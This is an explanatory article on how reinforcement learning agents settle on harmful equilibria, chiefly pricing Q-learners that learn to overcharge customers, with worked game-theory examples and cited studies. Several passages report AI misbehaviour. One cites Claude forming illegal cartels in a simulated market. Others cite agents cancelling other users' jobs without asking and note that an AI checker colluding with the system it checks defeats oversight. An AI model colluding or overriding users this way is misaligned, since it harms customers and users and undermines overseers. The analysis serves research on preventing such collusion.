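# Keeping reinforcement learning agents from coordinating on harmful equilibria

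## When coordination between learning agents does harm

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program being trained, called an agent, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions, the agent shifts towards actions that score well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists recommendations, marketplaces, physical systems and the later stages of language-model training among the method's practical uses.

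When several agents learn side by side, each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and the group often settles into a stable pattern of joint behaviour. Some patterns are useful, such as all cars keeping to one side of the road. Others are harmful equilibria, which are stable outcomes that are worse than another reachable outcome for the agents, the people who use them, or outsiders. Outsiders are people whom the agents' joint behaviour affects but whose payoffs are not part of the agents' rewards. In the standard example, pricing programs learn to keep prices high, and the outsiders are the customers. An equilibrium can benefit the agents and hurt everyone else, so whether it is good or bad depends on whose payoffs are being considered.

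### How a single agent learns

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop in which an agent in state $s$ uses a rule, called its policy, to pick an action $a$. The environment returns a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, and the loop repeats. The aim is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. If the task has no end, that sum can grow without limit, so designers usually multiply a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for each step it is delayed. A reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 if $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 0.001 if $\gamma = 0.5$. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$.

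Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to look for a good policy, and much of the research on learned overcharging uses it. The agent keeps a table with one entry, $Q(s,a)$, for each action in each state. The entry is a running estimate of the long-run reward from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Most of the time the agent picks the action with the highest entry, and now and then it tries another. After each step it updates one entry:

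$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

The agent keeps most of its old estimate and mixes in a small share $\alpha$ (the learning rate) of a new one, which is the latest reward plus the value of the best action in the new state, discounted by $\gamma$. For example, if $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, the old estimate is 20, the reward is 3 and the best action in the new state is also valued at 20, the updated estimate is $0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times (3 + 18) = 20.1$. If the agent keeps returning to the same state and earning 3, the estimate rises towards 30, the discounted value of earning 3 per step forever.

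This procedure finds the best policy for one agent in an unchanging environment, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Rawat warns that such global guarantees are absent once the problem is too big for a table. A second learner creates a different problem. *Recent Developments in Machine Learning Methods for Stochastic Control and Games* (2023) points out that, from each agent's point of view, the environment now shifts as the other agent learns. Each agent is therefore estimating the value of actions against a rival that will soon behave differently.

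The ordinary Q-learning update rule doesn't refer to a rival agent. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) contrasts classical Q-learning, where a player uses only its own table, with Nash Q-learning, where each player estimates everyone's payoffs and computes an equilibrium from them at every step. Any coordination between ordinary Q-learners has to come through the rewards and states they observe.

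### Two sellers and their customers

Such learners may end up in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates, and a Nash equilibrium need not lie on it.

In this example, two sellers each choose a high or a low price. The table includes a column that descriptions of such games usually omit.

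| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1 earns | Seller 2 earns | Customers get | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| High | Low | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Low | High | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Low | Low | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

If the sellers meet only once, each does better by pricing low, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other prices high and 1 instead of 0 if the other prices low. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to price low. This is bad for the sellers, since 3 each Pareto-dominates 1 each. If we consider only the sellers' two columns, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the "cooperative" solution is for both to price high.

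In the last column, the sellers' cooperative outcome has the lowest total of the four, because moving to it from low prices gives the sellers 4 more between them and costs customers 6. The total counts a customer's unit the same as a seller's, which some might dispute, but high prices still rank last as long as a customer's unit counts for more than two thirds of a seller's.

The Pareto test does not rule out the high-price outcome, whether or not customers are counted. When the table includes customers, no row dominates any other, so all four outcomes lie on the frontier.

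Real sellers set prices repeatedly, and this changes which prices are stable. Suppose both sellers follow this rule: price high today if both priced high yesterday, and otherwise price low. A seller who sticks to the rule earns 3 a day, worth $3/(1-\gamma)$ in total. A seller who undercuts earns 4 today and 1 on every later day, worth $4 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Sticking to the rule is worth at least as much as undercutting whenever $\gamma$ is at least 1/3. At $\gamma = 0.9$, sticking to the rule is worth 30 and undercutting is worth 13. High prices are then a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, although pricing low every day remains one as well.

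A Q-learner could store this rule as eight numbers, one for each of its two actions after each of the four possible pairs of prices from the previous day. We can't tell from the theory whether two learners with no prior knowledge will learn the rule, but experiments with simulated markets show that they can end up charging prices above the competitive level.

### Harm to the agents, to outsiders and to users

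The game can produce two of the relevant harms. Agents that set low prices in the one-shot game miss an outcome that is better for all of them, while high prices in the repeated game hurt people outside the game.

Agents can miss a better outcome even when they want the same thing. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on the American rule of pulling to the right for emergency vehicles and another on a rule of pulling to the left. Together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. This outcome is not an equilibrium, because either model would do better by switching sides, and two agents that kept learning together would have reason to switch. The sellers' one-shot problem is harder to escape because neither seller can improve the outcome alone.

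The problem persists in newer models. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose among services that could complete eight of their requests, and groups built on five different models left some of that capacity unused. Part of the cause seems to be that agents in a group act alike. For two of the models, results differed markedly depending on whether all nine agents saw the same random number or each saw its own, even though both conditions used the same numbers overall and the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate.

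The remaining harm falls on the people the agents act for. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave several users an agent each and had the agents share a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared these teams with a single coordinator agent that served all the users. With a shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Teams that could not communicate achieved 7%.

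A coordinator has every request in front of it, so one might put the gap down to missing information. The clinic results suggest that there is more to it. Where patients revealed their circumstances over several calls, Opus 5 teams booked 70% of urgent cases properly and the coordinator 85%. In four fifths of the cases the teams missed, some agent held all the relevant facts by the end and the patient still had no appointment in time. (For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 the figure was 47%, so information mattered more there.)

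Users' interests can also conflict with one another. Some models' agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Paliskara and colleagues found that runs with such interference usually scored higher for the group as a whole, but that does little to help a researcher whose overnight job was cancelled.

Agents that cooperate too well can also harm their users. Several proposals for making AI safe use one system to check another, and Hammond and colleagues observe that these schemes depend on the two not working together. If the two systems settle on a pattern of behavior that earns both a good score, the person who set up the check loses, even if no outsider is involved.

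### How cooperative AI came to see the problem

Researchers in multi-agent learning long had little reason to worry about too much cooperation, because their best-known results were in chess, Go and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) counted citations and found that 10–15% of machine-learning papers' references to multi-agent work were to work on games of pure conflict, compared with about 2% for economics papers. Yet such games are rare. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes, the great majority contain some common interest. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues proposed shifting the emphasis to cooperative AI, a research programme to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare.

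That aim doesn't specify whose welfare counts as joint, a problem the paper discusses in a section on downsides. Better cooperation within a group can harm people outside it. Criminals also benefit from reputation systems, and a more united country can be more dangerous to its rivals. Cooperation can also undermine competition that serves the public. Societies forbid students from sharing exam answers and firms from agreeing on prices, and Dafoe and colleagues cited work suggesting that pricing software might make collusion more likely without any explicit communication. They also worried about coercion, because the ability to understand other agents and make credible commitments is as useful for threats as for promises.

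They hypothesize that large and widespread increases in cooperative skill tend, on balance, to make people better off. Part of their argument is almost a matter of definition. Cooperation benefits those who cooperate, so harm comes only as a side effect, and if everyone's skill grows, the benefits should often outweigh the harm. They also argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out between rivals, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. Finally, they cite biological and human history, in which larger cooperative structures have tended to outdo smaller, parasitic ones.

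This claim may be right about the long run, but it is little help to the customers in the two-seller game. The skill is not widely spread in that game, since the sellers have agents and the customers have none, and the side effect (a loss of 6) is larger than the direct benefit (a gain of 4). The point about cancelling out does not apply to the customers either, because they have no skill to match the sellers'. Dafoe and colleagues accept that much depends on the social context, and they leave open when particular gains in cooperative skill do more harm than good.

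### Collusion without intent or secrecy

Five years later Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, listed unwanted cooperation as one of three basic ways groups of AI agents fail. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share the same objective, like the two drivers. Conflict, which they define broadly, is any outcome off the Pareto frontier when agents' interests partly overlap and partly clash, including wars and overfishing. Collusion is cooperation where we do not want it, as in markets.

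They expect miscoordination to ease as systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse with better systems, because in those cases the agents' own objectives lead them away from the outcome people want.

Sorting a case into this scheme requires first deciding what the system is for. Suppose two sellers both price low. The outcome is off the frontier of the sellers' own payoffs, so it looks like conflict by that measure. A competition authority would look at the same agents and the same prices and see a market working well.

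Hammond and colleagues summarise the ordinary meaning of collusion as secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others, usually in breach of a law or rule. For AI, they define it simply as unwanted cooperation. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adopts their definition and adds that in repeated games collusion can be an equilibrium among self-interested agents, as it is for the two sellers.

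The older ingredients of collusion, such as agreement, intention and secrecy, fit a Q-learning table badly. Suppose a seller's agent has learned that after a day of high prices, another high price is worth 30 and undercutting is worth 13, so it prices high. None of the table's eight numbers represents an agreement or the customers, and it is hard to say where among them an intention would be. Nothing is secret either, since the prices are public and an engineer could print the whole table. The usual distinction between explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, where they do not, also becomes unclear when yesterday's price is all that one agent ever learns about the other. Hammond and colleagues add that a common cause can align agents' choices without any message, and that existing law may not cover such cases.

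Other definitions of collusion still require secrecy or communication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines collusion as secret collaboration, though it acknowledges that AI systems may collude without malicious intent and that collaboration may arise through observation and imitation alone. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) defines collusion by the harm the agents' actions did, regardless of how the agents view their own interests, but it also requires explicit or implicit communication. Secrecy and messages are useful signs for detecting collusion, but a definition that requires them would exclude two pricing programs that never exchange messages, even if customers paid the same prices. Collusion is therefore better defined by its effect, as cooperation between agents at the expense of outsiders or users, with or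 without communication or intent.

Hammond and colleagues judged that most research on AI collusion was either speculative or showed that it can emerge in simple settings, and that even fewer works proposed ways to reduce it. The exceptions they list are mostly confined to particular markets. The most general, *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023), proposes preventing collusion by altering the game the agents play, including their rewards. It tested three such alterations, though Hammond and colleagues note that it used only toy games. Funders have begun to support work on the risks of interacting agents. In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a funding call with Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and two other backers, offered up to $1 million per project.

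### The same skills serve both ends

Methods that help agents cooperate can also help them collude, which complicates work on remedies. Dafoe and colleagues had already noticed this, and *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about today's language-model agents. The communication and coordination that let these agents solve shared tasks also let some of them collude against the rest.

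*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes risks in training agents either to cooperate or to compete. Training them to work as obedient members of a team may make them quick to join a group that is doing something it should not. Training them to compete invites conflict and exploitation, and can also produce collusion. After Anthropic trained Claude to hold its own against hostile agents and to run a business, the model began forming illegal cartels in a simulated vending market. The behaviour disappeared once Anthropic dropped that training.

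Hammond and colleagues list giving more weight to future rewards among the simplest known ways to make learning agents more cooperative. This could prevent overfishing when fishing boats share a lake. In the two-seller game, however, raising the discount factor from 0.2 to 0.5 takes it past the threshold of 1/3, and high prices become an equilibrium. If the sellers move to it, their joint earnings rise from 2 to 6 a day. By any measure of cooperation based only on the agents, this would be progress.

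## Why learners settle on one equilibrium and not another

Two sellers who meet every day can end up with stable high prices or stable low prices, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium does not favour either. Which one their agents reach depends on the agents' starting values, how much they experiment and how their learning rule responds to results. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. The problem is easiest to follow in a game without customers, where both players agree on which outcome is better.

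### The stag hunt

In a stag hunt, two hunters choose at the same moment what to hunt. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter earns:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 3. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria because neither hunter gains by switching alone, but both hunters prefer the outcome where they hunt stag.

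Suppose the partner hunts stag with probability $p$. Hunting stag then earns $4p$ on average and hunting hare earns 3, so hunting stag is better only if $p$ is above 3/4. Two untrained agents that choose at random start at $p = 1/2$, where hunting stag earns 2 on average. Each agent therefore shifts towards hare. This lowers $p$ for the other agent, which makes hunting stag even less rewarding, and both end up hunting hare.

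Rawat describes a result by Börgers and Sarin that links this kind of learning to the replicator equation, a model from evolutionary game theory in which an action spreads if it earns more than the average. If both agents hunt stag with the same probability $p$, the equation is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(4p-3)$$

The last factor is the advantage of stag over hare. Below 3/4 it is negative and $p$ falls to 0, and above 3/4 it is positive and $p$ rises to 1. The stretch from 0 to 3/4 is hare's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning ends at hare. (A bonus for hunting stag, or a reward that includes the partner's payoff, can move the threshold. Later sections deal with both.)

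Stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, because every player earns more there than at hare. Hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in a symmetric game with two actions means it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to play either. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) relates risk dominance to what an agent loses when its partner departs from the equilibrium, and uses this to explain why simple learners may end up at hare. A stag hunter's payoff drops from 4 to 0 if its partner switches to hare, while a hare hunter loses nothing if its partner switches to stag.

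In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) measured the basins directly by training pairs of agents from 441 starting points on a grid. They used policy gradient, which adjusts the probabilities of an agent's actions to raise its expected reward. In their version of the game, the agents reached the stag equilibrium from 27.0% of the starting points.

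Settling on hare can be reasonable. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes a stag hunt played over many steps. The most risk-averse agents settled on hare, with returns of about 20 per team, while less risk-averse agents settled on stag, with returns of about 60. When the experimenters disturbed the partner's behaviour, the stag hunters' returns fell sharply, while the hare hunters kept most of theirs.

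### High prices as a stag hunt

The sellers' repeated game has the same structure if we limit each seller to two strategies. A seller can price low every day, or follow the rule from the previous section, which is to start high and keep pricing high as long as both sellers did so the day before. With a discount factor of 0.9, two sellers who follow the rule earn 30 each, and two who always price low earn 10 each. If only one follows the rule, it earns nothing on the first day and 9 in total, while the other earns 13.

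Following the rule is the better choice if the other seller does so with a probability above 1/18. For a general discount factor $\gamma$, the threshold is $(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$. It equals 3/4, the same as in the hunt, when $\gamma = 0.4$, and is below 1/2 when $\gamma$ is above 0.5. For sellers who give that much weight to the future, high prices are both payoff dominant and risk dominant. Playing safe then favours the outcome that is worst for customers, whereas in the hunt it led to the outcome that was worse for both players.

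In this calculation, each seller chooses between two complete strategies. A Q-learner instead builds its strategy one table entry at a time, and it might never learn the rule.

### How Q-learners get from low prices to high ones

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) proves that Q-learners can learn to collude under certain conditions. The iterated prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as the sellers' repeated game, with "cooperate" meaning pricing high and "defect" meaning pricing low. Each agent remembers only the previous round, and the agents learn by self-play, meaning that both choose their actions from a single Q-table.

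An agent with this memory has 16 possible strategies. Only three are fixed points when both players use the same one, meaning that there are Q-values for the strategy that the learning rule leaves unchanged on average. The table shows these three and a fourth, lose-shift, which the agents pass through while learning.

| Yesterday's prices | Always defect | Grim trigger | Pavlov | Lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
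| Both high | Low | High | High | Low |
| Both low | Low | Low | High | High |
| One high, one low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Fixed point? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Grim trigger is the sellers' rule from the previous section. Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift", is the same except that both sellers return to high prices after a day on which both priced low.

Pavlov is a fixed point if exploration is rare enough and the discount factor is high enough:

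$$\gamma > \frac{r_{DC} - r_{CC}}{r_{CC} - r_{DD}}$$

Here $r_{DC}$ is what a seller earns by undercutting, $r_{CC}$ what each earns when both price high, and $r_{DD}$ what each earns when both price low. With the sellers' numbers, the threshold is $(4-3)/(3-1) = 1/2$. Pavlov punishes for only one day. A seller who undercuts gains 1 today, earns 1 instead of 3 tomorrow, and returns to high prices the day after, so the punishment deters undercutting only if a loss of 2 tomorrow outweighs a gain of 1 today. Grim trigger never returns to high prices after a deviation, so a discount factor of 1/3 is enough for it.

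Bertrand and colleagues showed that agents that begin by always defecting can still learn Pavlov, even without exploration, if their starting values are optimistic, meaning higher than the returns the agents go on to receive. We can trace the steps using the sellers' payoffs, a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. Suppose that the table's values after a day of low prices are 20 for another low price and 15 for a high price. After a day of high prices, they are 28 for a low price and 25 for a high price, and a low price also has the higher value after mixed days.

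Both agents price low and earn 1 a day, so their estimate of the value of pricing low after low prices falls from 20 towards 10, the value of earning 1 a day forever. After 69 days it drops below 15, their estimate for pricing high, and they switch to a high price. They are now playing lose-shift, so they price high one day and low the next. Pricing low after a high day is worth only about 19.5 in this cycle, so their estimate for it falls from 28. Six days later it drops below 25, their estimate for pricing high after a high day. From then on the agents price high after high prices as well, which is the strategy called Pavlov. Their estimate for doing so climbs from 25 towards 30, so they keep pricing high.

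The outcome depended on the starting values. If the table's starting value for a high price after low prices had been 8 instead of 15, the low-price entry would have settled at 10, which is still higher than 8, and the agents would have priced low forever.

Bertrand and colleagues suggest training the agent first against a partner that acts at random, so that nobody has to pick optimistic values by hand. In the two-seller game, pricing low every day is worth 25 against a random seller, who leaves its price high half the time, but only 10 against a seller who also always prices low. They used this kind of start to test deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. After 500 iterations against a random agent, the network played against itself while its exploration rate fell from 1/2 to 1/100. It went from always defecting to the Pavlov strategy in about 6,000 iterations.

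The theorem's guarantee is slightly weaker when the agents explore. If exploration and the learning rate are small enough, the agents very probably reach either Pavlov or lose-shift. Under lose-shift, customers would face high prices only every other day. Too much exploration prevents cooperation. In simulations with optimistic starting values, no run with an exploration rate of 0.2 ended in cooperation.

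The main limit of the proof is that it assumes self-play. Two firms that train their own agents have separate tables, so one may switch to high prices while the other still prices low. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) studied separate agents that also never stop exploring, as a firm might want if demand keeps changing. Such agents never settle permanently but keep moving among the 256 possible pairs of strategies, so Meylahn and Schäfer measured the share of time they spend in each. They found that the agents can spend most of their time playing cooperative strategies.

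One way to predict which equilibrium agents will settle on is to compare how hard it is for them to leave each one. If the best action's value in the Q-table is well above the alternative's, it takes a long run of unlucky rewards to reverse their order. A boundary based on this comparison predicted whether cooperation would dominate in simulations, with scores between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

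We can make the comparison roughly by hand if we ignore exploration. In the two-seller game with a discount factor of 0.9, the best action leads by 1 when both sellers always price low and by 0.8 under Pavlov, so low prices are slightly favoured. The payoffs in Bertrand and colleagues' experiments make undercutting much less tempting. Even with a discount factor of only 0.6, the lead is 0.2 for always defecting and 0.76 for Pavlov. Their experiments therefore used a game that favours cooperation, and may overstate how readily it would appear in other markets.

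Bertrand and colleagues also note that economists and reinforcement learning researchers have studied this behaviour almost independently. Economists object to it as collusion against consumers, while reinforcement learning researchers welcome it as learned cooperation. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but moving from always defecting to Pavlov gives two prisoners shorter sentences, whereas it gives two sellers higher earnings at their customers' expense.

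### Why exploring partners lead a team to the worse equilibrium

Agents on the same team have the opposite problem, since their designers want the equilibrium with the highest payoffs and standard methods often miss it. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to exploration. In their version of the stag hunt, an agent that hunts hare gets 3 if its partner hunts stag and 2 if its partner also hunts hare. Early in training the agents choose almost at random, often because designers add a term that encourages varied actions. Against a random partner, hunting stag yields 2 on average and hunting hare yields 2.5. Each agent therefore learns to prefer hare, which gives its partner more reason to do the same. By the time exploration fades and partners become predictable, both agents are hunting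 hare.

In Pareto Actor-Critic, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how good each combination of all the agents' actions is. When the method updates an agent, it replaces the partners' actual actions with the ones that would have been best for that agent. Stag is then worth 4 and hare 3, no matter how often the partner has hunted hare. Christianos and colleagues justify this for no-conflict games, in which the outcome that is best for one player is best for all, so the partners also have an incentive to choose the actions the agent assumes.

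The method reached the best equilibrium in all five training runs on each of the 21 structurally distinct no-conflict games with two players and two actions. Two standard methods did not do so consistently in three of the games, each of which resembles a stag hunt. The test is easier than it may appear, because 15 of the 21 games have only one equilibrium.

The Climbing game is harder. Both players receive the same reward:

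| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Play B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Play C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

In a game where two players share a reward and each chooses A, B or C, A yields −6.3 on average with a random partner, B −7.7 and C 3.7, so learners first move towards C. Once both play C, one player can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to B, and the other can then raise it to 7 by doing the same. To reach 11, both must switch to A at once, because if only one switches, the reward falls to −30. Pareto Actor-Critic reached 11, while two widely used methods, MAA2C and MAPPO, ended at a worse outcome.

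Agents that assume their partner will be helpful can still fail to coordinate when two outcomes are equally good. In the Penalty game, two combinations of actions give a reward of 10 and two others give −100. Agents trained with Friends Q-learning, an older method that makes the same assumption as Pareto Actor-Critic, sometimes aimed for different 10-reward outcomes and received −100. Pareto Actor-Critic avoided this because its actors gradually settled on one of the two.

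The method has to evaluate every combination of the agents' actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Christianos and colleagues built a version that needs less computation because it scores agents in pairs, but it did not reach the best outcome in a three-agent Climbing game.

The restriction to no-conflict games matters more for the question of harm, because "conflict" here means conflict among the players. If the two sellers meet only once, each prefers to undercut the other. An agent trained this way would expect its rival to price high, and would price low itself. If the sellers instead choose between the two repeated strategies, always pricing low or following the rule, both prefer 30. This is therefore a no-conflict game, and the method would lead them to high prices.

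### Choosing the equilibrium through the learning rule

Later work has tried to reach better equilibria without assuming the partner will behave well. Shcherbinin and colleagues used a form of opponent shaping, which trains an agent to account for how its behaviour changes what other agents learn. An agent that hunts stag now makes its partner more likely to hunt stag later, and their method adds a term for this effect to the ordinary update. The share of starting points that led to stag rose from 27.0% to 42.6%. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, 32–37% of runs ended in cooperation, compared with 8% for ordinary policy gradient.

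The added term does not vanish at an equilibrium, so agents that keep using it settle slightly away from any equilibrium of the original game. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore fade the term out once the agents are inside the right basin. They can define the right basin by any external standard, such as the players' payoffs or social welfare, but that standard only determines which runs count as successes and is not used in the update.

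*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) builds on an older theory of what happens when agents occasionally make mistakes. Mistakes can move a pair of agents out of any equilibrium, but some equilibria are easier to leave than others. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the agents still spend a positive share of their time there as the mistake rate shrinks to zero.

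In log-linear learning, a standard example, one randomly chosen agent reconsiders at each step and picks an action that earns $r$ with probability proportional to $\epsilon^{-r}$, where $\epsilon$ is the mistake rate. Consider a stag hunt in which hunting stag earns 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always earns 3. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an agent chooses hare one time in 11 if its partner hunts stag, and chooses stag one time in 1,001 if its partner hunts hare. In the long run, the pair spends 100 times as long both hunting hare as both hunting stag, and this ratio grows as mistakes become rarer.

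A learning rule designed by Marden and colleagues leads a group of agents to spend most of its time on the combination of actions with the highest total reward. Each agent is labelled "content" or "discontent". Content agents nearly always repeat their last action, while discontent agents choose at random. An agent is more likely to become content after a high reward.

Zhang and colleagues showed how to extend such rules to games with several stages, and tested both in a two-stage stag hunt. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates each, log-linear learning concentrated on hare and the other rule on stag, although the rewards were the same. Designers can therefore influence the outcome through the choice of learning rule, without changing any payoffs. For now this option is mostly theoretical, because the guarantees hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long convergence takes, and each agent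 has to observe what the others do.

The total reward also counts only the players' rewards. In the sellers' one-shot game, it is highest when both sellers price high. That outcome is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game, but sellers' agents that used Marden and colleagues' rule would still spend most of their time at it.

### Several good outcomes and no common target

Learning is less reliable when a game has several equilibria, even for agents that compute equilibria explicitly. Rawat cites experiments by Hu and Wellman in which Nash Q-learning converged in every trial of a grid game with one equilibrium, but in only 68–90% of trials of a game with three. Players in the stag hunt at least have an obvious equilibrium to aim for. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) considers bargaining problems, which have several Pareto-optimal equilibria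 and players who disagree about which is best.

In one example game, two people want to attend a concert together. If both choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Judging which outcome is better for the pair requires a welfare function, a rule that combines the players' payoffs into a single score. If the rule adds the payoffs, Bach scores higher, by 5 to 4. If it takes the lower payoff, Stravinsky scores higher, by 2 to 1. If it multiplies the players' average payoffs, tossing a coin to decide which concert both attend scores highest. The players then average 3 and 1.5, which gives a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert.

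These welfare functions are all impartial between players, and a reasonable developer could choose any of them. Some outcomes are harder to defend because no impartial welfare function favors them. For example, if one equilibrium gives the two players payoffs of 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, no such function would rank the second equilibrium higher, even though the second player prefers it.

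Agents can fail to coordinate when their developers train them separately. In the March 2021 working draft *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues used LOLA, an opponent-shaping method, to train agents on a repeated version of the concert game. Agents from the same training run earned an average of 2.69 and 1.34 per round, while agents paired from different runs earned only 1.30 and 0.70. Each run had produced a sensible convention (always Bach, always Stravinsky, or taking turns), but the conventions often differed between runs.

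They also trained agents to maximise a stated welfare function. When both agents maximised the total payoff, agents from different runs earned 3.87 and 0.97. When one maximised the total and the other a function that penalises inequality, both earned 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents from different LOLA runs cooperated without trouble, because that game has only one cooperative outcome.

Stastny, Riché and colleagues propose agents that accept more than one welfare function and switch when they detect that their partner is following a different one. These agents failed to coordinate only when they had no welfare function in common. However, an agent that accepts two functions will give way to one that accepts only the function it prefers, so every developer has a reason to build the second kind. If they all do, the agents go back to earning nothing.

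In the two sellers' table, both pricing high is the best of the four outcomes whether we measure welfare by the sum of their payoffs, the lower payoff or the product of the payoffs. If the customers count as a third player, low prices are best by all three measures.

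## How pricing agents learn to overcharge customers

The two sellers in the earlier sections could only price high or low. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) gave Q-learning agents 15 prices to choose from and let them compete in a more realistic simulated market. The agents still learned to charge well above the competitive level. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment many times and keep finding high prices. Researchers still disagree about what keeps the prices high.

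### The simulated market

Two firms sell similar products, each of quality 2 and each costing 1 to make. In every period both firms set a price at the same moment, and each potential customer buys from one firm, from the other or from neither. Firm 1's share of the potential customers is

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

Economists call this logit demand. The 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing. The 0.25 sets how sensitive customers are to price, and a smaller number would make more of them switch to the cheaper firm. Firm 1's profit per potential customer is $(p_1 - 1)\,q_1$.

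If the firms competed only once, the only Nash equilibrium would be for both to charge 1.473. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.925. The agents choose from 15 equally spaced prices, from slightly below 1.473 to slightly above 1.925.

Each agent chooses from 15 prices and remembers both agents' prices from the previous period, so there are 225 possible states and its table has 3,375 entries, one for each price in each state. The discount factor is 0.95. In the version Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the learning rate is 0.15 and the agents explore heavily at first. The chance of a random price is still 67% after 100,000 periods and drops to about 2% after a million. A session ends when neither agent's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods.

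Researchers measure the result with a collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. There are two versions, one based on average profit and the other on average price:

$$\text{profit index} = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N} \qquad\qquad \text{price index} = \frac{\bar p - p^N}{p^M - p^N}$$

Here $N$ marks the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game and $M$ the monopoly outcome. Calvano and colleagues calculated the index from profits and found an average of 0.85 with two firms. The index stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the two-firm experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, but calculated the index from prices and found 0.67.

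The two results are closer than they look. The same price, 1.775, gives a price index of 0.67 and a profit index of 0.87, because profits change little as prices approach the monopoly level. Comparing studies therefore requires checking which index each one uses.

### What customers lose

We can also use the demand model to calculate the harm to customers. Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its buyer minus the price. Under logit demand, the average surplus per potential customer is 0.25 times the natural logarithm of the denominator in the formula above. The denominator is 17.47 when both firms charge the competitive price and 3.70 when both charge the monopoly price.

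| | Competitive | Typical learned price | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.473 | 1.775 | 1.925 |
| Potential customers who buy nothing | 6% | 17% | 27% |
| Joint profit | 0.446 | 0.644 | 0.675 |
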